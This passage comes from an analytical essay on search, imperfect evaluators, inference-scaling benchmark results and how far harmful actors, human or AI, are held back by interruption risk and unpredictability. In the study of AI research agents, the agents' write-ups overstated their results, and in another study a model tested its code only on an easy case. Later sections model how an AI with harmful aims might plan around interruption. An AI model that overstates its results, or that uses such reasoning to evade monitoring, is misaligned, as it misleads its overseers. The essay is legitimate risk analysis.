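After 50 draws, further searching is nearly worthless, although the searcher probably hasn't yet produced anything that works. A test that passed only 0.5% of the wrong draws would raise the share of passing draws that work from 17% to 67%. Keeping the original test but using a better model, one whose draws work 10% of the time, would raise it to 69%.

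Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed this ceiling in practice in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They had language models write many solutions to simple programming tasks, kept those that passed the standard tests, and checked them with much more thorough ones. Solutions from weaker models were more likely to pass the standard tests but fail the thorough ones. Several of the weak models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model, however many solutions they wrote. A test that wrongly rejects good solutions does less damage than one that wrongly accepts bad ones, because the searcher can usually keep drawing until a good one passes.

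The researchers also asked how many attempts are worthwhile if computing is free but acting on a wrong solution does harm. When a wrong solution did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they tested. Models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts went mostly to hard tasks, where a passing solution was more likely to be wrong. These models are now old, and the best number of attempts varied a lot between them, but the ceiling follows from arithmetic and applies to any test that passes some wrong answers.

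A pass that comes only after many failures is also weaker evidence that the answer is right. If a test passes 5% of wrong answers, about one in 20 attempts will pass even if all of them are wrong, so a first pass on the twentieth try means very little. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts rechecked mathematics answers that an automatic check had accepted. The share of wrong answers rose with the number of attempts needed to pass. Language models acting as judges underestimated the problem.

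Newer models have not solved this problem. Iyengar found on three sets of programming tasks that wrong answers from more capable models are more likely to pass, although these models also give fewer wrong answers. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) describes GPT-5.6 Sol writing a program to simulate how solid objects deform. The model tested the program only on a perfect cube, where it worked, and the program then failed an independent test on a distorted shape.

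In *FeatureArc* (2026), coding agents added features to programs in stages. When a stage ended with the agent's own tests passing, it also passed hidden tests only 52.7% of the time. In comparisons between attempts at the same stage of the same task, 52.9% passed the hidden tests if the agent's own tests had passed, and 47.9% did if they had failed. The agents' own tests were therefore hardly better than no evaluator at separating good attempts from bad ones.

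The hidden tests can be wrong too. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in one set of tests, of which 24 made the tests reject correct work and two made them accept incorrect work. In all but one case, the researchers had at first blamed the AI model. Some failures in such studies may therefore be the evaluator's mistakes, so the agents may be somewhat better than they look.

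### Longer runs with and without notice of success

The most direct evidence on feedback comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, June 2026) reports how well leading models perform when they can use far more compute than usual. The study covers seven benchmarks and 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026, though only two of the models were tested on all seven benchmarks.

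The main experiment tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks. TerminalBench contains practical command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Pro requires changes to real software. FrontierMath contains very hard mathematics problems, HealthBench contains medical conversations, and Humanity's Last Exam contains expert questions from many fields. Each model did ten runs of every task, with a limit of 5 to 30 million tokens and 999 submitted answers per run. In five of the runs, the system reported whether each answer was correct or, on HealthBench, gave it a score. In the other five, it confirmed only that the answer had been saved.

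The next table shows average gains in percentage points, except for HealthBench's first figure, which is in benchmark points. The first column of gains compares the full budget with the largest budget typically used in published tests. The next two show how much the models gained by submitting more answers after their first. The last shows the gain from splitting the full budget among ten separate runs.

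| Benchmark | Larger budget | More answers, no notice | More answers, with notice | Ten runs instead of one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 1.3 | 8.4 | 12.4 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.3 | 12.7 | 16.0 | 2.8 |
| FrontierMath | 11.7 | 5.3 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| HealthBench | 0.3 | 12.7 | 15.7 | 28.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.9 | 9.3 | 25.2 | 18.9 |

Telling the models when they had succeeded helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where it nearly tripled the gain from further answers. The models had no tools there, so they could not check an answer by running code. Telling them also made a statistically significant difference on SWE-Bench Pro, but not on the other three benchmarks. On two of those, TerminalBench and FrontierMath, the models could run code, which gave them some feedback of their own. FrontierMath also had only 12 problems, too few to detect a modest effect.

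McFadyen and colleagues counted a model as having levelled off if its score was rising by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. All six models levelled off within the usual budget on HealthBench, but on TerminalBench all six were still improving at the limit of 10 million tokens. Results were mixed on SWE-Bench Pro, FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early while newer ones mostly kept improving.

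The remaining two benchmarks tested computer security skills, and the models always learned whether they had succeeded. All ten models that attempted a set of 71 short security puzzles were still improving at 50 million tokens. On the simulated 32-step network attack discussed earlier, three of the five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest had levelled off at a low score and the newest at a high one.

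When the models weren't told whether their answers were right, most runs ended because the model kept submitting the same answer. This happened in at least 92% of such runs on every benchmark except TerminalBench, where it happened in 66%. The other runs used up their token budget. A larger budget would have done little for the runs that ended in repetition.

Separate runs helped most on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, where a model can give a complete answer quickly. Ten short runs began to outperform one long run at a total budget of about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench and 219,000 on Humanity's Last Exam. On the other three benchmarks, the total budget had to reach at least 5 million tokens, because with less, each short run ended before the model had made much progress. Newer models gained less from separate runs, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than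 with one long one.

These figures overstate what a searcher without a good evaluator would get. Even in the runs without notice, McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submitted answer was correct, and they scored separate runs the same way. A real user has to pick one answer. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the results on most benchmarks, most of all on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

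AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this and related work, concludes that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent. Most of the results fit this conclusion, although the large gain from separate runs on HealthBench shows that a model can produce better answers but be unable to pick them out.

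### Testing becomes the bottleneck

Searchers often combine an unreliable evaluator that uses few resources with an accurate one that uses many. A drug company might have a model rate thousands of molecules and then test the most promising few in a laboratory. The table shows the average true gain, in standard deviations, when the model's ratings have a correlation of 0.3 with the true values and the laboratory test is perfect.

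| Proposals rated | Top-rated proposals tested | True gain of the best one tested |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | about 2.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | about 2.8 |
| 10,000 | 100 | about 3.2 |

Running ten times as many tests improves a search more than generating a hundred times as many proposals. As AI makes proposals easier to produce, the number of good tests increasingly limits the search.

A survey of scientists suggests that this is already happening. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. On average, they said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and 25% said it had shrunk. They also reported spending substantial time checking AI output. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck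 is moving to physical experiments and validation.

The survey relies on the scientists' own impressions, and a backlog can grow because people have more good ideas or because they can run too few tests. The 25% whose backlog shrank show that AI can also speed up testing, or help people discard bad hypotheses sooner. The scientists also reported a shift towards safer questions. If that is widespread, making ideas easier to generate may not lead researchers to test more long shots, even though under Weitzman's rule they would often test those first.

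*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that asked AI agents to invent and test a new training method for AI models that worked as well as one people had recently published. The human method teaches a model from its own earlier mistakes, and the agents had never seen it. They could run experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. According to Owen's full report, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated their results.

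The test doesn't show how much of the shortfall came from poor evaluation, because the agents may not have thought of a good method. Comparison with a single human invention is also a narrow basis for judging them. The optimiser's curse would produce overstated write-ups like these if the agents picked their best experimental result and believed it, but the overstatement could also reflect a tendency to exaggerate any result.

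*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a related study that gave agents the main research questions of two unpublished papers and thousands of dollars for models and computing. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The study's organisers contrast this with the many narrower tests in which agents have made progress because success was easy to verify.

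### Better evaluators

A strong reply is that AI improves evaluators as well as proposals, and a better evaluator makes every draw more useful. A simulation can replace some laboratory tests, and a more capable model may recognise a good plan that an older one would miss. Codreanu and colleagues counted more than 2,600 specialised scientific models, many of which predict the results of experiments. If an inexpensive simulation raised the correlation from 0.3 to 0.6, the searcher with 10,000 draws would gain twice as much from the same number of draws.

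Searchers can also use extra computing to judge each draw more carefully. Suppose a searcher can make 10,000 ratings, each with a correlation of 0.3 with the truth. Rating 10,000 draws once each and picking the top-rated one gives a true gain of about 1.2 standard deviations. Rating 1,000 draws ten times each and picking the one with the highest average gives about 2.3 if the errors are independent. If the errors in any two ratings of the same draw have a correlation of 0.9, averaging barely improves accuracy, and the gain falls to about 1.0.

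AI raters tend to make the same errors, as the studies of correlated instances showed. Iyengar reports that on one set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight language models acting as judges. Adding judges can even make the accepted answers worse. A majority vote amplifies whichever verdict most judges favor, so the accepted answers get worse when voting raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones. Iyengar found this harm on the mathematics problems but not on a set of science questions.

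Evaluators will improve faster in some fields than in others. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) points out that only a few fields have a check that certifies a correct answer, such as a proof checker for mathematics. In those fields, imperfect feedback hardly limits a search. AISI's security puzzles also have a clear sign of success. AISI measures the length of these tasks by how long a skilled person would take, and raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length that the best models complete 80% of the time from roughly two hours to 14 hours.

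Simulations are harder to trust for plans that depend on how people and institutions will react. Running the same simulation again repeats its mistakes, and a long search tends to find the options the simulation overrates most. Developers can correct an evaluator by comparing its scores with known results, but a new and extreme strategy may have few or no past cases to compare. An evaluator that works well on ordinary options may therefore be least reliable on the exceptional ones a long search is meant to find.

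## Which limits remain for harmful strategies

An evaluator that fails on exceptional options limits every search, whatever its goal. Someone who intends harm also faces people trying to stop the search, can't test many plans openly, and still has to carry out the chosen plan. Whether these obstacles keep outcomes moderate depends partly on how much harm the actor wants.

### Limited and unlimited aims

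An actor with a *limited aim* wants a particular result, such as a sum of money or a day of headlines, and gains nothing by going further. Suppose one plan in 1,000 would achieve that result and the actor can recognise it. The chance of finding such a plan is about 10% in 100 draws (1 − 0.999^100) and almost 100% in 10,000. Easier search therefore makes this actor about ten times as likely to succeed, but gives them no reason to look for a more harmful plan.

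An actor with an *unlimited aim* always prefers more harm, so easier search also increases the scale of its actions, especially when the distribution of outcomes has a heavy tail.

Actors with limited aims can also cause extreme damage, because an aspiration level is only a minimum and they may accept a plan that does far more damage than they needed. Suppose actors draw plans from a Pareto distribution of damage. Ninety-nine of them each take the first plan that causes at least 10 units, while one other actor makes 10,000 draws and keeps the most harmful. The 99 cause about 20 units each on average, or 1,980 in total. The most destructive of them causes about 176 on average, almost the same as the other actor's 177, because the 99 together examine about as many plans as the one. The result changes if limited actors reject plans that go too far, and there is a long debate about whether violent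 groups do.

### What violent groups want

Brian Jenkins, a terrorism analyst at the research organisation RAND, said at a 1975 meeting that "terrorists want a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead" (Los Angeles Times, 2008). In *Will Terrorists Go Nuclear?*, Jenkins (1975) argued that terrorists' power comes from spreading fear and so gaining publicity for their cause, and that most have no interest in destruction on a vast scale. In *Terrorism and the Nuclear Safeguards Issue*, Jenkins (1976) added that mass casualties could alienate the population.

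Almost 20 years later, Jenkins's former RAND colleague Bruce Hoffman challenged this view, according to *Catastrophe Update*. Jenkins himself eventually revised it. In *The New Age of Terrorism*, he writes that many terrorists now want "a lot of people watching and a lot of people dead". The deadliest attacks killed tens of people in the 1970s, hundreds in the 1980s and thousands on September 11, 2001.

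Jenkins explains why the earlier restraint weakened. Terrorists had held back partly from a sense of morality and also to hold their group together, keep their supporters and avoid a crackdown. But long conflicts made groups more brutal, squeamish members left, and ethnic hatred and religious fanaticism replaced political agendas. Attacks also became so common that it took more deaths to make headlines. This last change could push even an actor who cares only about publicity towards greater harm, much as Simon's aspiration levels rise when satisfactory options become easy to find.

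An actor who wants attention may fall between the limited and unlimited cases. Suppose attention grows with the natural logarithm of the damage, so that every doubling of the damage adds the same amount. With Pareto options and a cost of 0.01 per draw, this actor accepts any plan that does at least 7 units of damage, while an actor who values damage for its own sake requires at least 100. If the cost falls to 0.0001, the minimum rises about tenfold for the attention seeker, to 71, and a hundredfold for the other actor, to 10,000.

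The revision still leaves room for restraint. Jenkins notes that some terrorists operate below their capacity and that even fanatical groups argue about which killings are counterproductive. Busher and Bjørgo (2020), in *Restraint in Terrorist Groups and Radical Milieus*, write that almost any group, looked at closely, shows some restraint in its choice of targets or in the scale or style of its violence.

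Research on how these groups make decisions also counts against a single model of what they want. Shapiro, in *Terrorist Decision-Making*, summarises a 2003 review by McCormick that divided theories into three kinds. Strategic theories treat terrorism as a rational response to opportunities and constraints, organisational theories explain it by groups' internal dynamics, and psychological theories mostly ask why individuals join. Shapiro finds good evidence that groups try to match means to ends with limited information, although they often damage their own cause. Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller, in *In the Opponent's Shoes*, similarly conclude that terrorists have bounded rationality, rather than being fully rational or irrational.

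Such actors may end up far from the worst thing they could do. Jenkins contrasts two ways of anticipating attacks. Analysts can start from a weakness and imagine the worst that someone might do with it, or they can play the attackers and plan an operation. The second exercise produces a narrower range of attacks, because some plans turn out to be unattractive or too difficult. Real terrorists may also consider many methods but keep returning to familiar ones. Playing the attacker gives a better idea of where a real searcher stops than worst-case analysis does, since worst-case analysis estimates the most that an attacker could achieve.

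Resources also affect the scale of an attack. Shapiro describes work suggesting that groups with little money have strong reasons to start small, and that the risks of a large attack become more tolerable as groups grow richer. If AI lowers the price of a complex operation, poorer groups might tolerate those risks sooner.

AI may also weaken restraint by replacing people. Members who object, leave or inform the police limit what a group can do, and Jenkins thinks major operations still need cooperation and trust that are hard to establish online. A person who uses AI systems instead of accomplices has fewer people to persuade. An AI system with a harmful aim of its own would have no community of supporters to alienate, though it might depend on people for money, equipment or access. The history of human groups is therefore weak evidence that such a system would hold back.

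### Free draws and the risk of being stopped

Even an actor with an unlimited aim and free computing has a reason to stop searching, because the police, an informer or the company that runs the AI model may intervene before the actor acts. *Terrorist Decision Making in the Context of Risk* reports that terrorists from a wide range of ideologies and organisations weigh security and risk continuously and rationally.

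The stopping point follows from a small change to the equation for the reservation value. Let h be the interruption risk in each period, z the best option so far, and X the best draw of the next period. An actor who is interrupted gets nothing. Acting now gives z. Searching for one more period and then acting gives, on average,

(1 − h) · E[max(X, z)] = (1 − h) · (z + E[max(X − z, 0)])

The actor is indifferent when this equals z. Subtracting (1 − h) · z from both sides leaves

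h · z = (1 − h) · E[max(X − z, 0)]

The left side is the expected loss from being stopped, and the right side is the expected improvement if the actor gets through the period. As z rises, the loss grows and the improvement shrinks, so once another period is not worth the risk, no later period will be either.

With exponential options and one draw per period, the expected improvement is e^(−z). If h is 1%, the equation becomes 0.01z = 0.99e^(−z), which gives a stopping point of about 3.4 times the average option. With 100 draws per period, the chance that the best of them exceeds x is 1 − (1 − e^(−x))^100. For large z, the expected improvement is then close to 100e^(−z), and the stopping point rises to about 7.2 times the average option. The table gives the results for all three distributions.

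| Distribution | Draws per period | Stopping point | Chance of being stopped before acting | Average outcome if the actor does act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 0.87 | 7% | 0.93 |
| Uniform | 100 | 0.98 | 1% | 0.99 |
| Exponential | 1 | 3.4 | 23% | 4.4 |
| Exponential | 100 | 7.2 | 12% | 8.2 |
| Pareto | 1 | 9.9 | 50% | 20 |
| Pareto | 100 | 99 | 50% | 199 |

Interruption risk limits a search most when the tail is heavy. Cutting the search cost per draw to a hundredth raised the Pareto searcher's stopping point a hundredfold, but making a hundred times as many draws at the same interruption risk raises it only tenfold, which is still a large increase in harm. An interruption takes away whatever the actor has found, so the better the plan in hand, the more the actor risks by continuing.

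The stopping point depends on how many draws the actor can make for each unit of risk. Cutting the risk from 1% to 0.01% per draw has almost the same effect as making 100 draws at once, and gives the exponential searcher a stopping point of 7.2 again. Someone who can search in private therefore gains as much as someone who can search quickly. If the risk were zero and draws were free, the equation would give an unlimited actor no stopping point.

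Speed also helps an actor with a limited aim. If one plan in 1,000 would work and the actor faces a 1% risk of being stopped in each period, trying one plan per period gives only about a 9% chance of finding a workable plan in time. Trying 100 per period raises the chance to about 90%. Interruption is therefore a good defence against an actor with modest aims only if the actor searches slowly.

Faster searching may attract attention, though. In November 2026, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that malicious activity by AI agents had crossed a significant threshold. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) explains that the attackers' tools succeeded without human help, but traded stealth for speed and left conspicuous traces.

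This noise would have to raise the risk a lot to cancel out the gain in speed. If making 100 draws per period raised the risk from 1% to 10%, the exponential searcher's stopping point would fall from 7.2 to 5.0, which is still above the slow searcher's 3.4. The risk would have to reach about 35% per period to lower the stopping point to 3.4. Somebody also has to read the traces in time to interrupt the attack, although identifying and arresting the attackers a month later may prevent the next one.

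The company that supplies the AI is better placed to intervene early. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the company identified and disrupted a campaign that misused its models. Someone who runs an open-weight model on private machines avoids this monitoring but usually has to accept a weaker model. Getting better proposals therefore usually means accepting a higher risk of interruption.

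The calculation assumes that every plan is equally easy to carry out once found. In practice, a more harmful plan may need more people and time, making it more likely to fail or leak. Shapiro describes an argument that governments will pay more for information about more damaging attacks, so only groups whose members are unusually loyal can carry them out. Suppose each extra unit of harm multiplies the chance of success by e^(−0.2), or about 0.82. A plan of size z then causes z · e^(−0.2z) units of harm on average, which is largest at z = 5. Even an actor with unlimited computing that had already found both plans would prefer this one to one twice its size.

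Easier search does not change this limit, but it does shift if AI lets the actor manage with fewer people. If each extra unit of harm multiplied the chance of success by e^(−0.1) instead, the best size would double to 10.

### What a test costs

Computing is most of the search cost only where a computer can run the test. The next table shows how many tests one searcher can run in a year, one after another, if each takes a minute, a week or a year. It also gives the average best outcome from that many draws, assuming each test reveals the true value.

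| Time per test | Tests in a year | Average best outcome, exponential | Average best outcome, Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minute | 525,600 | 13.7 | 1,285 |
| One week | 52 | 4.5 | 12.8 |
| One year | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Software is close to the top row. The searcher usually learns within minutes whether a program works, and a failed attempt on a private copy of a system neither harms nor alerts anyone. Laboratory work is nearer the middle, because the searcher must wait for cells to grow and chemicals to react. Plans that depend on how governments or markets respond may allow only one trial, because testing such a plan means carrying it out. Extra copies of an AI system help in the lower rows only if the searcher can also pay for more laboratories or try several plans at once, and both increase the risk of discovery.

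The evidence of misuse fits this ordering, since the clearest cases involve computers. In September 2025, Anthropic disrupted a cyber espionage campaign by a group that it linked to the Chinese state. *Inside the First AI-Driven Cyber Espionage Campaign* (Underhill, 2025) reports that AI carried out up to 90% of the intrusion activity.

A year later, such methods seemed to be spreading to attackers with fewer resources. CircleID's *Cyberattackers Are Using AI Across More of the Kill Chain, Anthropic Reports* summarises Anthropic's findings that AI agents were automating more stages of attacks and reducing the expertise and resources attackers needed. *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns* (Riley, 2026) makes a stronger claim in its headline. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reports that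 Google's analysts came to a similar view the same month.

These reports are good evidence that AI makes attacks possible for more people, but weaker evidence that it makes the worst attacks worse. They describe familiar activities, such as breaking into systems and stealing data, that used to take more skill or staff. This resembles a limited actor succeeding more often. The companies can also report only the attackers they noticed, who may be less careful than the rest. Both companies sell AI products, so they have an interest in how the public sees the threat.

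The evidence from laboratory work is different. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model dual-use work, which has both beneficial and harmful applications. About half could use leading language models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

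Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within what chance would produce. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. Based on a statistical model of all the results combined, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). People with AI also tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

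The trial removed several obstacles that a real novice would face. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, a stock of materials, and language models without the usual safety filters, and nobody was trying to catch them. Most still failed, which supports the view that practical skill limits what people can do with good instructions. Both groups also rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which fits this view.

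But the models in the trial are now about a year and a half old, and newer ones may give better advice or get more information from a photograph of a failed experiment. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect on completion. It also tested only novices. An expert who already has the practical skills may be held back by a lack of good ideas, which is where AI helps most. Robots or commercial laboratories could also do some of the manual work.

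Modest benefits at each step could also compound. If a project has five independent steps and a novice has a 50% chance of managing each, the chance of finishing is about 3%. If AI raised the chance at each step to 70%, the chance of finishing would be about 17%. In Hong and colleagues' model, the improvement for the whole core sequence is much smaller, at about 1.3-fold. The steps are also probably not independent, because people who can manage one are more likely to manage the next.

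### Defenders search too

Defenders can use the same tools to find dangerous options first and remove them. This lowers the maximum harm anyone can achieve, unlike interrupting a search. Suppose there are a million options whose harm follows a Pareto distribution, and defenders block the most harmful 1%. The worst option does 1,772 units of harm on average before blocking and about 10 after. With exponential options the maximum falls from 14.4 to 4.6, and with uniform ones only from 1 to 0.99. Blocking the worst options therefore helps most when the tail is heavy, which is also when easy search is most dangerous.

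Defenders have to find all the most harmful options, however, which is harder than an attacker's task of finding one. If the defenders miss one in ten of these options, the worst one remaining still does about 560 units of harm on average under the Pareto distribution and about 12.1 under the exponential. Defenders also have to judge which options are the most harmful, and evaluators tend to be least reliable on extreme cases.

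Cheap AI helps both attackers and defenders find software flaws faster, but it can still favor attackers if repairs don't speed up as much. Suppose a program has one serious flaw. The attacker and the defender each have the same constant daily chance of finding it and take 100 days on average. The defender then needs 10 days to repair it. The attacker has about a 55% chance of finding the flaw before the repair is finished. If both search a hundred times as fast but the repair still takes 10 days, the attacker is almost certain to find it in time.

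The result is very different if the defender can search before the attacker has access. With 30 days of private testing, a defender searching at the original speed has a 26% chance of finding the flaw, while one who searches a hundred times as fast is almost certain to find it and can repair it before release. Faster search therefore helps defenders of new software, but it helps attackers where repairs are slow or never made. Old equipment that is hard to update may become more dangerous even as new systems become safer.

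The tendency of AI models to produce the same ideas also helps a defender who searches first, because an attacker who uses the same public model will often find flaws the defender has already found. The advantage is smaller if the attacker uses a different model or unusual instructions.

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, are optimistic about defence. They suggest that people with AI tools could greatly expand the use of software with a mathematical proof of security, and note that such software protects against malicious people as well as AI systems. Critics reply that a proof holds only if its assumptions do. A proof about a program may not cover a fault in the chip that runs it, and nobody can give a similar proof that a defence against a biological threat will work. If AI systems do most of the defending, people also need to be able to trust those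 systems.

In most fields, defenders can also test openly, share what they learn, buy the best models and control access to scarce materials. An attacker has to do much of this in secret. Attackers seem likely to gain more at first where tests are quick and repairs are slow, as with neglected computer systems. Defenders are better placed against plans that need rare materials or many people, because they can watch for those materials and groups without predicting the exact plan.

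### Long plans in an unpredictable world

Barak and Edelman argue more broadly that extra information processing has diminishing returns as plans become longer, which would limit even a very capable AI system with harmful aims. They compare this to weather forecasting, where complex models do much better than simple ones over a few days but lose this advantage as the forecast extends further. The world contains many people and organisations that are hard to predict, so a strategy that depends on a long chain of moves and countermoves will tend to fail however much computing went into it.

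They therefore expect AI to have its greatest advantage in work that people can judge on its own merits within a short time, such as engineering. They think a long-term AI planner should be compared with people who have short-term AI tools, not with people alone. They also cite Swedish data in which the chief executives of large companies scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average on a cognitive test, lower than doctors at 1.2. If processing information quickly were the key to long-term strategy, they would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%.

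Long plans are fragile because the risks of each step compound. If each step has a 90% chance of going as expected, a plan with 10 steps works about 35% of the time and one with 30 steps about 4%. More thinking does not improve these odds when the uncertainty comes from events nobody can predict.

But a planner doesn't have to fix every step in advance. If it can notice a failed step and try once more, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and the 30-step plan works about 74% of the time. When search takes little effort, the planner can more easily find an alternative after each surprise. Retrying helps only if the failure doesn't end the plan. If half of all failed steps lead to discovery, the 30-step plan works only about 18% of the time. Unpredictability is therefore a stronger limit when failures can lead to interruption, because the planner may be stopped before it can correct its mistakes.

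Critics also object that money and technology can keep accumulating for a long time, so an agent that collects resources may not need to foresee how it will use them. Barak and Edelman answer that simple rules capture most of the predictable part of the future, which leaves little for a complex strategy to exploit. That answer is reasonable for forecasting but less convincing for an agent that can act on the same simple rule faster than its rivals.

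The Swedish data are also weak support. Companies choose leaders for experience, connections and social skills as well as reasoning, so we can learn little from the figures about what a much better reasoner could achieve with the same experience. A commenter under the essay objects that an AI system needs only one long-range strategy that works, so the argument would have to rule out every such strategy. If outcomes have a heavy tail, rare exceptions matter more than the typical plan. Finding an exception is still difficult, because the searcher cannot test a ten-year plan by running it several times.

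The essay is also out of date in describing reinforcement learning as having had very limited success outside games and other simple settings. Developers have since used it to train agents for long and varied tasks. This weakens one reason to expect AI systems to be bad at long-term planning, although it does not make the world more predictable.

The argument applies least to harms that come quickly. Barak and Edelman themselves expect AI to surpass people at hacking, where an attacker learns within minutes whether an attempt has worked. Unpredictability also does not keep the damage small. An actor who cannot foresee the results of a plan may fail completely or cause far more harm than intended, and someone who wants only destruction has little reason to care what form it takes.
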